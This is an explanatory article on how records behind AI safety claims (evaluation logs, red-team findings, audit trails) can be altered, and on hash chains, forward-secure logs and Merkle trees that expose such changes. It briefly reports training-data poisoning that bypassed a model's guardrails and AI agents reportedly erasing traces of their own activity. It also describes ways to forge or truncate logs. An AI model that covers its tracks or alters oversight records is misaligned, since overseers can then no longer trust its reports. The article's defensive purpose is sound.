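# Tampering with the records behind AI safety claims, and how to detect it

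## What records do safety claims rest on, and what can be done to them?

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system meets a stated safety standard, presented with evidence to an overseer. An overseer is anyone who must judge the claim, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator, a company's board, a court or a customer. Overseers rarely watch the tests themselves, so they read records of them, which are mostly computer files that the system's developer made and keeps. An integrity attack is an unauthorized or concealed change to such a record, including deleting it, replacing it or giving it a false date. These changes are hard to prevent when whoever keeps the files may have a reason to change them, so engineers often try to make records tamper-evident, which means that others can detect a change even if nobody could have prevented it.

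Suppose a developer claims that model M gave prohibited help in 2 of 400 red-team attempts. A red team attacks a system to find its faults. Here it tried 400 times to get M to answer requests that the developer forbids, and succeeded twice. If the developer has promised a failure rate of at most 1%, M passes with a rate of 0.5%, but would fail with five failures instead of two.

### Five records behind one number

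The safety claim depends on the dataset M learned from, because a developer could have trained M on the 400 test requests, with a refusal as the right answer to each. M would then pass the test without being much safer elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS on secretly modified AI systems, ask developers to keep notes with the data that give the web address and collection time of each source, the name of the model that wrote any synthetic sample, and a log of every filter and transformation. Engineers with access to the storage and companies that supply parts of the dataset can write to it. Strangers can also change it indirectly. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its model R1, after which users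 could bypass the model's safety guardrails.

A model registry records which model versions exist, where their files are and which are approved for use. It ties the name M to a particular file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In MLflow's open-source registry, an entry has a unique name, numbered versions, a link to the training run behind each version, and tags such as "validation_status:approved". It can also have an alias, a movable label such as "champion" that points to one version. Whoever reassigns the alias can change which model the public uses without changing the label. Who can do this depends on the installation, because MLflow relies on the surrounding platform for role-based permissions. Databricks (2020), which sells such a platform, described four permission levels that an administrator can assign for each model: none, read, edit and manage.

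The evaluation log is the file that testing software writes as it runs. *Log Files*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing tool Inspect, lists the contents: the task, the model, the time, the settings, the overall results and, for each sample, the input, the output, the target answer and the score. M's log would have 400 samples. By default, Inspect saves the file in a folder under the tester's working directory. A reviewer may have a good reason to change a score later, such as a bug in the grading program, and Inspect's editing function keeps the old value next to the new one, with an author and a reason. But the editor can type in any name as the author, and the same documentation shows how to load a log, change it and save it over the original. It warns that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it", which is meant to stop people running code from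 strangers' logs but applies equally to the scores.

Red-team findings are the testers' own write-ups. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual elements: the prompt and the response (or the whole conversation), the category of harm, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. The testers may be employees or outsiders, but the developer usually collects the findings and decides which examples to publish. A finding also needs to identify the version tested, because OpenAI's testers sometimes get an early snapshot without safeguards and sometimes the finished product, and a result on one is weak evidence about the other. Software can also write findings. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that turns every automated attack into a finding with a severity grade,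 a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, and a link to the full exchange. Whoever configures the platform influences every finding it produces.

The last kind of record is the audit trail, which shows who ran, changed and approved what. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes entries with a time, an actor, an event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Software generates some entries, such as "evaluation" or "checkpoint saved", and people add others to record an approval or a waiver and their reasons for it. For M, such a trail would show who started the 400 attempts, whether anyone had run them before, and who signed off on the result. The paper presents a design and a small demonstration library, and reports that in many current deployments the same information is scattered across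 experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A trail scattered this way has no single keeper or set of permissions.

### Why a theft leaves the claim true

Security engineers group their goals into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne define confidentiality as keeping sensitive information secret, integrity as keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted, and availability as keeping systems running when people need them.

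Suppose a thief copies M's weights, the evaluation log and every finding. The developer has lost something valuable, and whoever now has M may do harm with it. But M still gave prohibited help in 2 of 400 attempts, and the log still shows that. Now suppose nobody steals anything, M really failed nine times, and someone with access to the log changes seven of the failures to refusals. No secret has leaked and no alarm has gone off. The claim is false, and an overseer who reads the log carefully will come away believing it. (An outage is easier to deal with in this respect, since the overseer at least notices that the log is missing.)

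A breach of confidentiality can also lead to a breach of integrity. A thief can use a stolen password to alter records, and stolen test requests can end up in a training dataset. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list manipulation alongside model theft and data exfiltration among the dangers when outside evaluators work remotely. Still, defenders have put more effort into confidentiality and availability than into integrity. Banerjee and Aarne argue that commercial pressure takes care of availability and that confidentiality has at least a published framework, RAND's report on securing model weights, while integrity has no equivalent. They worry more about the model than the records around it, for instance about an attacker who replaces its weights with a poisoned set, but their definition of integrity applies equally well to an evaluation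 log.

### Eight ways to change the records

In each of these examples an overseer reads "2 of 400" and draws the wrong conclusion.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Edit | M failed 9 times in 400 attempts. Someone rescores seven of the failures as refusals. |
| Delete | M failed 9 times in 407 attempts. Someone removes seven failures from the log. |
| Insert | M failed 2 times in 100 attempts. Someone adds 300 invented refusals. |
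| Reorder | The developer approved M's release and tested M afterwards. Someone swaps the two entries in the audit trail. |
| Backdate | The developer chose the 1% limit after seeing the result. Someone dates the decision a month before the test. |
| Substitute | The red team attacked a more cautious model. Someone points M's registry entry at a different file, which the developer then releases. |
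| Show different versions | The regulator receives a log with 2 failures, and the board receives one with 9. |
| Omit | The red team ran the 400 attempts four times. The developer hands over only the best run. |

An attacker who changes one record often has to change others to match. If the attacker deletes seven failures from the log, the red-teamers may still have their write-ups of those seven conversations, and the audit trail may still show the original count. These overlapping records protect the overseer only if different people control them, because a single administrator with write access to all five can make them agree.

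Omission differs from other kinds of tampering because every file the overseer receives may be exactly as the software wrote it. The overseer can't discover three omitted bad runs by inspecting the good one, so they need an independent count of how many runs took place.

Tampering with records can mislead an overseer, and it can also change the AI system itself. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) deals with AI systems that keep or discard new skills based on recorded test evidence, and points out that tampered evidence can make an unsafe change look like a verified improvement.

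### Altered records and records that were false from the start

Most of these examples begin with a record that was accurate when someone made it, but many records are wrong from the start. Suppose the program that grades M's answers works badly in French and marks seven prohibited answers in French as refusals. The log then leaves out those seven failures and lists only 2, so it is wrong even if nobody alters it afterwards.

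The French log and the log with seven rescored answers could be identical, character for character, but an overseer needs different evidence to detect each problem. Comparing the log with an earlier copy would reveal the rescoring but not the error in the French log, which is in the earliest copy too. To find that error, someone has to read the answers, repeat the test or examine the grader. Similarly, a developer that collected Pliny's malicious text as training data could keep a perfectly accurate record of collecting it, and the data would still be poisoned.

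Some cases are hard to classify as either fabrication or alteration. The 300 invented refusals were never true, but adding them alters a log that was accurate. A backdated memo may have had its false date since the first draft. In practice, it matters more whether a trustworthy trace existed before the change. For a date, that means a trace held by someone else.

*AIBoMGen* (2026), a proposal for recording how developers train models, points out that model cards (the summary sheets that developers publish with their models) are still self-declared statements without cryptographic verification or external oversight. Cryptographic verification can show that a card hasn't changed since the developer issued it, but checking whether it was accurate in the first place requires external oversight.

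### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any change to the data gives a different one. Imagine a file that contains only the number of M's failures. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, changing that number from 2 to 1 has this effect:

```
2  →  d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
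1  →  6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
```

Both values come from *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), a primer by the US standards institute NIST, which also explains why hashes are hard to forge. Given a file, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash, so an outsider cannot alter a log and still match its original hash. Nor can anyone feasibly create two files of their own choosing that share a hash. This matters when the developer is the suspect, because a developer could otherwise prepare an honest log and a more favorable one together and switch between them later. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take about 2^128 calculations, which the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would have needed about 36 trillion years to complete.

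Hashes have practical limits. If the hash is stored in the same folder as the log, an attacker who alters the log can calculate a new hash and overwrite the old one, so the overseer needs a copy of the original hash that the attacker can't reach. A mismatch also doesn't show what changed or why. For example, UK AISI's Inspect can convert a log from one file format to another, which changes the hash even when nobody has tampered with the log.

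A digital signature links a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer has two mathematically related keys: a secret key (also called a private key), which the signer guards, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer's computer uses the secret key and the file to compute the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made from that file with the matching secret key. If a red-teamer signs a finding, the developer can't reword it without making the signature invalid, and the red-teamer can't easily deny having signed it. But a signature shows only that someone with the secret key signed exactly those bytes. It doesn't show that the contents are true, or that the key's owner signed them, since anyone who steals the key can sign with it. Protecting a whole log, including the order of its entries, also requires chains or trees of hashes.

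As of December 2026, there is also reason for caution about signatures. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, a joint statement from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie many of today's signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.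 If Valsorda is right, an attacker might work out a developer's secret key from its public key and use the secret key to sign an altered log.

Valsorda thinks that ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard, is holding up, and it looks like the sensible choice for records that must stay reliable for years. Otto notes that separate research from Anthropic found no practical break but left the company "somewhat less confident" about the standard in the long run. Hashes seem more secure. *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites an executive at the security company Tenable who knows of no public evidence that AI speeds up a brute-force attack on SHA-256. The executive estimates that a quantum computer making a trillion guesses a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe to find a file that matches a given hash.

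Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from, what happened to it on the way and who was responsible. M's provenance would run from a version of the dataset, through a training run with particular settings, to a file of weights, and from there to the registry entry and the 400 attempts. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for audit records of AI-assisted work, treats reconstructing such a chain and proving that nobody has altered the record as separate requirements. A developer can meet one without the other. A detailed history in an editable spreadsheet proves little, and so does a signed hash of a file that nobody can trace to a training run. The two work best together, with the provenance record identifying each file by its hash as well as its name, because the developer could later give the name "M" to a different file.

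## Who would alter the records, and has it happened?

Most people with a reason to alter M's records would want M to look safer than it is. But a rival company or a hostile government might want it to look less safe, and so prefer the overseer to read "9 of 400" when the true count is 2. Banerjee and Aarne's ranking of the groups that might tamper with AI systems is a good place to start, but it concerns models and training data. Applying it to an evaluation log is an inference, and the order would probably change.

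### Who might tamper with an AI system

Nation-states come first in the ranking. A government may want to hold back a rival's AI industry or gain an advantage on the battlefield, and it has the money, skilled teams and a stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker). Governments have carried out similar attacks on nuclear programs and industrial control systems. But a government that gets caught would damage its diplomatic relations and might face retaliation, and it may not want to use up a zero-day on a minor target.

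Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack. The threat of prosecution deters many of them, but those who go ahead already have access and know where the monitoring is weak. Terrorist organizations get the same rating but a lower chance of success, because small budgets and limited skills push them toward crude methods such as planting text in public datasets. Banerjee and Aarne don't count criminals who are after money among the main suspects, since ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. They describe one way to profit, buying shares and then biasing a model that investment funds consult to favor them, but think it would be too laborious and unpredictable to attract many people. They also list AI systems that have developed goals of their own as a threat for the near future.

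The developer and its own staff are probably the most likely to alter evaluation records, because a false pass could let the developer release a product months earlier. A criminal gang would struggle to earn anything from a false pass. A poisoned model could be useful to a foreign government for years, while an altered log would get it only one wrong verdict. The government might still want to alter the log to hide the poisoning or to make a rival's safe model fail. It's hard to see what terrorists would gain from altering records.

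### Who can reach which record

The table applies this to the five records behind M's safety claim. Actual permissions vary from company to company.

| | Training dataset | Model registry | Evaluation log | Red-team findings | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Yes, by planting text on public sites | After a break-in | After a break-in | After a break-in | After a break-in |
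| Individual employee | If they prepare data | If they can edit entries | If they run tests or manage storage | If they write or collect them | If they administer the system |
| Developer's management | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer keeps it | Yes, once testers hand them over | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the evaluator runs the test | Yes, its own | Its own entries |

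An outside attacker can break in over the network, trick or recruit an employee, or go through a supplier. A single administrator's password may give the attacker access to all of the last four columns.

For individual employees, Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as motives. Employees may also alter records for more ordinary reasons. An engineer may have run the test with the wrong settings and not want to admit it, or a manager may have promised a launch date that depends on the result. Neither would necessarily think of a small correction to the log as an attack. They could lose their jobs or go to prison, although the law is not entirely clear. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but that, as far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer crime law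 covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access. They add that junior engineers can be dangerous because they work directly with the files and attract less attention than executives do.

Tampering ordered by a developer's leaders is a harder problem than tampering by a rogue employee, because the people who would normally investigate may work for the person who ordered it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Their concern is a chief executive who secretly makes a powerful model loyal to themselves, but the same powers would help an executive hide a failed test. Requiring two people to approve any change to the log doesn't help much if both report to that executive. Fines, lawsuits, lost customers and the chance that an employee will talk deter a company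 more than its internal controls do.

Evaluators also have motives to tamper. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for fees or early access to the next model, and a harsh result can put both at risk. It may also want to hide its own mistakes, or to find something alarming enough to attract attention. An evaluator mainly fears for its reputation, which deters it more from inventing failures than from hiding them. If M runs on the developer's servers, the developer may have its own copy of all 400 conversations and would use it to expose an invented failure, but it has no such reason to challenge an evaluator that changed seven failures to refusals.

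The Straits Times article *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) describes incidents in which AI agents tried to erase traces of their own activity. Investigators could not determine whether this was deliberate.

### Cruise: a report with the worst part missing

Some well-documented cases come from the car industry, where regulators and courts can force companies to hand over evidence. Two of them involve automated driving.

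On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car ran her over and stopped. Its detection system didn't detect her underneath, so the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise then had to file a report on the crash with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving within a day, update the report on the tenth day, and describe what happened before, during and after the crash. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, recounts the day after the crash. In a morning video call, Cruise employees described the crash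 to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties prevented the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its written report, which also left out the dragging.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), Cruise gave the regulator the full video, including the dragging, on October 3, before filing the report that omitted it. Cruise left the dragging out again in its ten-day update on October 11 and first described it in a report on November 3. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging all along.

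This record was false from the start because it left out information. The video exposed the omission, which neither an earlier copy nor a signature would have done. Cruise later reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. The criminal case ended in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it if the company keeps to the terms. Those terms included a safety compliance program and annual reports to the prosecutors. Cruise admitted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. The prosecutors gave it credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and for parting with the employees it had identified as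 responsible.

### Tesla: data that the company said it didn't have

The Tesla case is more ambiguous. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, and then two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and their lawyers began asking for the crash data in May 2023.

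They particularly wanted what Tesla calls a snapshot, a package of data that the car's computer compiles after a crash and sends to Tesla. Engineers can use it to make a video of what the car's systems were detecting and doing just before impact. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found camera footage and a diagnostic log but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

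The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers at the time. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the entire snapshot. The experts also found that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla after the crash. Tesla had had it on its own servers since the start of the lawsuit.

The plaintiffs argued this was deliberate. They alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, that the company had talked a police investigator out of requesting it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favor without a trial, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Bloom agreed it was negligent, but did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld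 the data or tried to destroy it. She noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, three months before trial. Tesla had to pay the legal and expert costs caused by its failure.

The court found that Tesla had negligently withheld a record, which turned out to be intact. The penalty is separate from the $243 million that a jury awarded in August 2025, which was for the crash and not for the missing data. Bloom upheld that verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's motion to overturn it discussed the data dispute at length and called it an "irrelevant issue", according to The Spokesman-Review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla's side, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

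The case is still useful to an overseer, perhaps more so because the judge didn't find bad faith. A company that says it has no record of something may be hiding it or may have searched badly, and the plaintiffs faced the same obstacle either way. Only the second copy, in the car, showed that Tesla's statement was wrong.

### Volkswagen: accurate measurements of the wrong behavior

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is older and didn't involve AI, but the company admitted to it in unusual detail. *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a 2017 announcement by the U.S. Department of Justice, describes the method. From 2006, engineers were developing a diesel engine for the American market, and realized that they couldn't meet new limits on nitrogen oxides with an engine that would also appeal to buyers. US regulators tested cars on rollers, using a pattern of speeds they published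 in advance. The engineers wrote software that recognized the pattern and turned the emissions controls up for the test and down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

The records here were the test results and signed statements that Volkswagen submitted to get each model approved. They were false from the start because Volkswagen claimed the results described how the cars would behave in normal use. Nobody had to change a number, since the cars really did emit as little as reported when tested on rollers.

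The fraud lasted almost ten years and covered about 590,000 cars. Its discovery began in March 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of cars on the road. They had tested only three vehicles, two of them affected Volkswagens. California's air regulator then ran its own tests. For more than a year, Volkswagen staff answered the regulator's increasingly specific questions with false explanations and supposed fixes. The BBC reported in *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* that one employee eventually confirmed the truth to the authorities, against supervisors' instructions.

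Volkswagen's staff also destroyed records, which is closer to an integrity attack than anything the courts or prosecutors established about Cruise or Tesla. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed to with the U.S. Department of Justice, in 2012 engineers used a document to explain the cheating software to two supervisors, and each supervisor told them to destroy it. In August 2015 a company lawyer learned that a litigation hold, an order to preserve documents for a legal case, was coming. The lawyer told engineers to "check" their documents first, and several took this as a request to delete them, FindLaw reported. They and their colleagues deleted thousands of documents.

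The same statement gives some support to Banerjee and Aarne's point about executives, for which Volkswagen is one of their examples. In late 2006, junior engineers objected to the software, and their own managers backed them. The head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand decided to go ahead anyway and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Engineers raised concerns again before a 2013 upgrade to the software, but a more senior supervisor approved it. The people in these accounts ranked below the parent company's management board, so an objection could be overridden by someone senior to the people objecting, without a chief executive.

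Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion brought the total to about $20 billion, or almost $34,000 per car. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

Penalties of this size may not deter people who are already committed to a deception. A large fine can discourage someone from starting, but it also gives someone who has already started a reason to keep hiding. In April 2014, a month after the road tests became public, Volkswagen staff gave a supervisor a presentation that covered the fines per car if regulators found the software. The company kept concealing the software for well over a year afterward.

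### How common is it?

These cases are very weak evidence of how often people tamper with safety records. They came to light because the concealment failed, or in Tesla's case because someone else found the data, and nobody can count the attempts that succeeded. Three known cases would suggest about six in total if overseers catch half of them, but about three hundred if they catch one in a hundred. We have no good way to estimate that fraction from the cases themselves.

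These cases are also unrepresentative. None involves an evaluation log, a red-team finding or a model registry, and only Volkswagen's includes proven destruction of records. Car crashes leave injured people who can sue, and anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust. If someone rescored seven of M's answers, there might be no victim who knew to complain and no outside measurement that would reveal the change.

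In each case the decisive evidence was somewhere the company didn't fully control: a video already with the regulator, a computer in police storage, a university's measurements. Without such evidence, tampering is probably more likely to succeed and less likely to appear in any list of cases. So if an overseer has never heard of a developer altering an evaluation log, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

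## How do signatures and append-only logs reveal a change?

Suppose the red team saves all 400 conversations with M in one file, and on the last evening its leader signs the file and sends the signature to the regulator. If anyone later rescores, deletes or swaps a conversation, the signature will no longer match the file. For a finished test, this takes little effort and works well as long as the leader's key stays secret.

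Many records need protection while they are still growing. An audit trail may run for years and a test may take days, and until the file is signed, anyone with access can change it. The software could sign each entry as soon as it writes it, but these signatures wouldn't reveal that entries had been deleted or reordered, because each signature covers only its own entry. If someone deletes seven failures and their signatures from a log of 407 signed entries, the other 400 signatures are still valid. Someone could also swap the order of M's approval and M's test in the audit trail without changing either signature.

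Numbering the entries before signing them makes a deletion show up as a missing number and a swap as numbers out of order. But if someone deletes the last entries, say 401 to 407, the log ends at 400, just as it would if the test had ended there. Anyone with the signing key can also renumber the entries and sign them again, and that key is usually on the computer that writes the log.

### Linking each entry to the ones before it

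A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on every earlier entry. Write r_i for entry number i, H for the hash function and || for joining two pieces of data end to end. Then:

```
h_0 = a fixed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

The software calculates h_1 from the starting value and the first entry, h_2 from h_1 and the second entry, and so on. In a log of 1,000 entries, h_1000 depends on all of them. If someone edits entry 5, the chain changes like this:

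```
before:  h_4 → h_5  → h_6  → h_7  → ... → h_1000
after:   h_4 → h_5' → h_6' → h_7' → ... → h_1000'
```

Entry 6 is unchanged, but h_6 is different because it is computed from h_5. The edit changes all 996 hashes from h_5 to h_1000. Deleting, inserting or swapping entries also changes every hash from that point on.

An attacker can't feasibly edit a log without changing its last hash. Kao (2026) shows why in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, which uses the same formula for records of AI work in areas such as clinical trials. If two different logs of the same length had the same final hash, comparing them backward from the end would eventually reach a step where different inputs gave the same hash. Finding two such inputs isn't feasible.

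But an attacker who controls the whole log can edit entry 5, then recalculate its hash and the 995 that follow. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) measured a test program that added 66,000 entries a second to a hash structure on one core of an ordinary processor of the time. At that speed, 996 entries take about 15 milliseconds. The new chain is consistent, so an overseer who has only the log can't tell it from the original.

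As with a single file, the overseer needs an earlier copy of the hash, here h_1000, that the attacker can't reach. The copy takes 32 bytes however long the log is. It protects only the entries that existed when the regulator received it. If the developer sends a hash every evening, someone can still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon.

### Erasing old keys

Forward security protects some of the entries written between those deliveries. Its aim is that someone who breaks into a computer today can't forge the entries it wrote yesterday, even if they find every key on it. Bellare and Yee described this goal for audit logs in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published a similar scheme, in which the logging computer starts by sharing a secret key, k_1, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry i, the logging computer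 then does the following:

1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the key k_i to calculate a message authentication code for the new chain hash. Such a code works like a signature, except that the same secret key both makes and checks it.
3. It calculates the next key, k_{i+1} = H(k_i), and permanently erases k_i.

Suppose an intruder breaks in just after entry 700. They find k_701 and can calculate every later key from it. To get k_700 or any earlier key, they would have to run the hash function backward, which isn't feasible, so they can't make a valid code for a changed entry 650. The trusted computer still has k_1, so it can calculate all the keys and check all the codes.

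The trusted computer has to check the code on every entry. In the original scheme, someone who wants to read the log early sends the trusted computer only the latest hash and code. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that the intruder can rewrite entry 650, recalculate the chain from there, and use the stolen key to make a valid code for the latest entry. That code passes the check. The codes on entries 650 to 700 don't match the new chain, but nobody notices until the trusted computer checks them one by one.

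Schneier and Kelsey state that nothing can protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder can then make the computer write anything. The scheme also depends on fully erasing the old keys, which is difficult if, for example, a backup has copied the computer's memory.

Forward security is useful against an outside attacker or an employee who gets access late, but it's a much weaker defense against the developer's management. Crosby and Wallach note that it assumes the logging computer is honest until the break-in. A developer that sets up the log can keep a copy of k_1 from the first day and forge any entry. Schneier and Kelsey do suggest their scheme for computers whose operators may want to "rewrite history", but this can only work if the operator can't copy the first key or change the software that erases it.

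### Cutting off the end

If someone deletes the last seven entries of a 1,000-entry chain, the remaining 993 still form a valid chain, identical to the log before entry 994 was added. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because the latest entries may show how an intruder got in, so the intruder will want to remove them. Someone who wanted to hide M's failures could do the same if those failures came last.

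Schneier and Kelsey's scheme ends each log with a closing entry. If a log is supposed to be finished but has no closing entry, somebody has probably removed entries from the end. An intruder can't forge a closing entry at an earlier position because the key for that position is gone. But a log that is still open has no closing entry yet, and Ma and Tsudik argue that the trusted computer then can't detect that entries were removed from the end unless it knows how many to expect.

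An intruder who breaks in after entry 700 and cuts the log back to 693 can't continue it with valid codes, because the next entry needs k_694, which no longer exists. The log would therefore appear to stop at entry 693. That would be suspicious on a server that writes entries all day, but it might look normal for a red-team test, since tests are expected to end.

Ma and Tsudik solve this by combining the codes or signatures for all the entries into a single value and erasing the separate ones. To remove the last seven entries, the intruder would need the combined value from before those entries, which the computer has already overwritten. However, checking one entry then requires checking the entire log. If the developer keeps the separate signatures to avoid this, an intruder can use them to build a combined value for a shorter log, unless the scheme has a further safeguard. A simpler protection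 is to send the overseer the number of entries along with the latest hash, but this again leaves entries added since the last delivery exposed.

Truncation has also been a problem in widely used software. The logging program journald, which comes with almost every modern version of the Linux operating system, has offered forward-secure "sealing" since 2012. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found three ways to defeat it, all of which had existed from the beginning.

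Journald seals its log with a different key for each period, such as 8:00 to 8:15, and erases each key when its period ends. Someone who breaks in at 8:35 should therefore be unable to forge an entry from 8:04. But the checking tool didn't check that an entry dated 8:04 was sealed with the 8:00 to 8:15 key, so the intruder could write a false entry with that time and seal it with a current key. The tool also didn't check for missing periods, so an intruder could cut off the end of the log and then carry on sealing. The third flaw let an intruder hide entries from anyone who searched the log with a filter.

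The developers of systemd, the software package that includes journald, fixed the first two flaws in version 255. According to SUSE, a company that distributes Linux, the developers had reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. SUSE rated the severity of the truncation flaw at only 2.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker first needs extensive access to the computer. That score seems too low, since sealing is meant for cases where an attacker already has that access. Dörre and Ottenhues explain in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* that even with the fixes, an intruder can forge or cut off entries from the period in which they break in.

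### Merkle trees

Hash chains are also inconvenient to check. To confirm that entry 5 belongs to a chain ending in h_1000, the regulator needs h_4, entry 5 and all 995 later entries. Checking a long log this way is slow, and the developer may not want to hand over 995 confidential conversations to prove that entry 5 is in the chain.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until one hash remains. This last hash is the root. For eight entries, the tree looks like this:

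```
                          root
                   /              \
              N1-4                  N5-8
            /      \              /      \
         N12        N34        N56        N78
        /   \      /   \      /   \      /   \
      N1    N2   N3    N4   N5    N6   N7    N8
      |     |    |     |    |     |    |     |
      r1    r2   r3    r4   r5    r6   r7    r8
```

N5 is the hash of entry 5, N56 is the hash of N5 and N6 joined, and N5-8 is the hash of N56 and N78 joined. Changing any entry changes every hash on the path from that entry to the root.

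Suppose the regulator has the root and wants to check entry 5. The developer sends the entry and three hashes: N6, N78 and N1-4. The regulator calculates:

```
N5   = H(r5)
N56  = H(N5 || N6)
N5-8 = H(N56 || N78)
root = H(N1-4 || N5-8)
```

If the result equals the root that the regulator already has, entry 5 was in the log at that position. The developer can't choose three false hashes that make a changed entry produce the same root, because that would again require two pieces of data with the same hash. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof.

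*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines these proofs for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The software also puts a 0 byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes, a step the calculation above leaves out. Without these bytes, an attacker could present a pair of hashes from inside the tree as if it were an entry.

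An inclusion proof also reveals a little about neighboring entries. If r6 contained only the word "refused", the regulator could hash that word, compare the hash with N6 and learn what r6 says. Developers can prevent this by adding random data to each entry before hashing it.

The same tree can provide a consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the regulator received the root N1-4 on Monday, when the log had four entries. On Tuesday the log has eight entries and a new root. The developer sends one hash, N5-8, and the regulator calculates H(N1-4 || N5-8). If this equals Tuesday's root, the first four entries on Tuesday are the four from Monday, unchanged and in the same order.

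One hash is enough here because four entries fill exactly half of the tree. If Monday's log had three entries, the developer would need to send four hashes: N3, N4, N12 and N5-8. The regulator would use N12 and N3 to rebuild Monday's root, and all four to rebuild Tuesday's. Laurie and colleagues show that a consistency proof for a log that has grown to n entries needs at most log2(n) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up.

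Consistency proofs also reveal truncation. If the regulator has a root for eight entries and the developer later presents a log with six, the developer can't show that the shorter log includes all eight entries. If the developer then adds different entries to bring the log back to eight or more, no valid proof will connect the old root to the new one.

An inclusion proof in a full tree of n entries needs log2(n) hashes. For a million entries, this is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. The table compares this with the average amount of data needed to check a randomly chosen entry in a hash chain, assuming the developer sends only a hash for each later entry.

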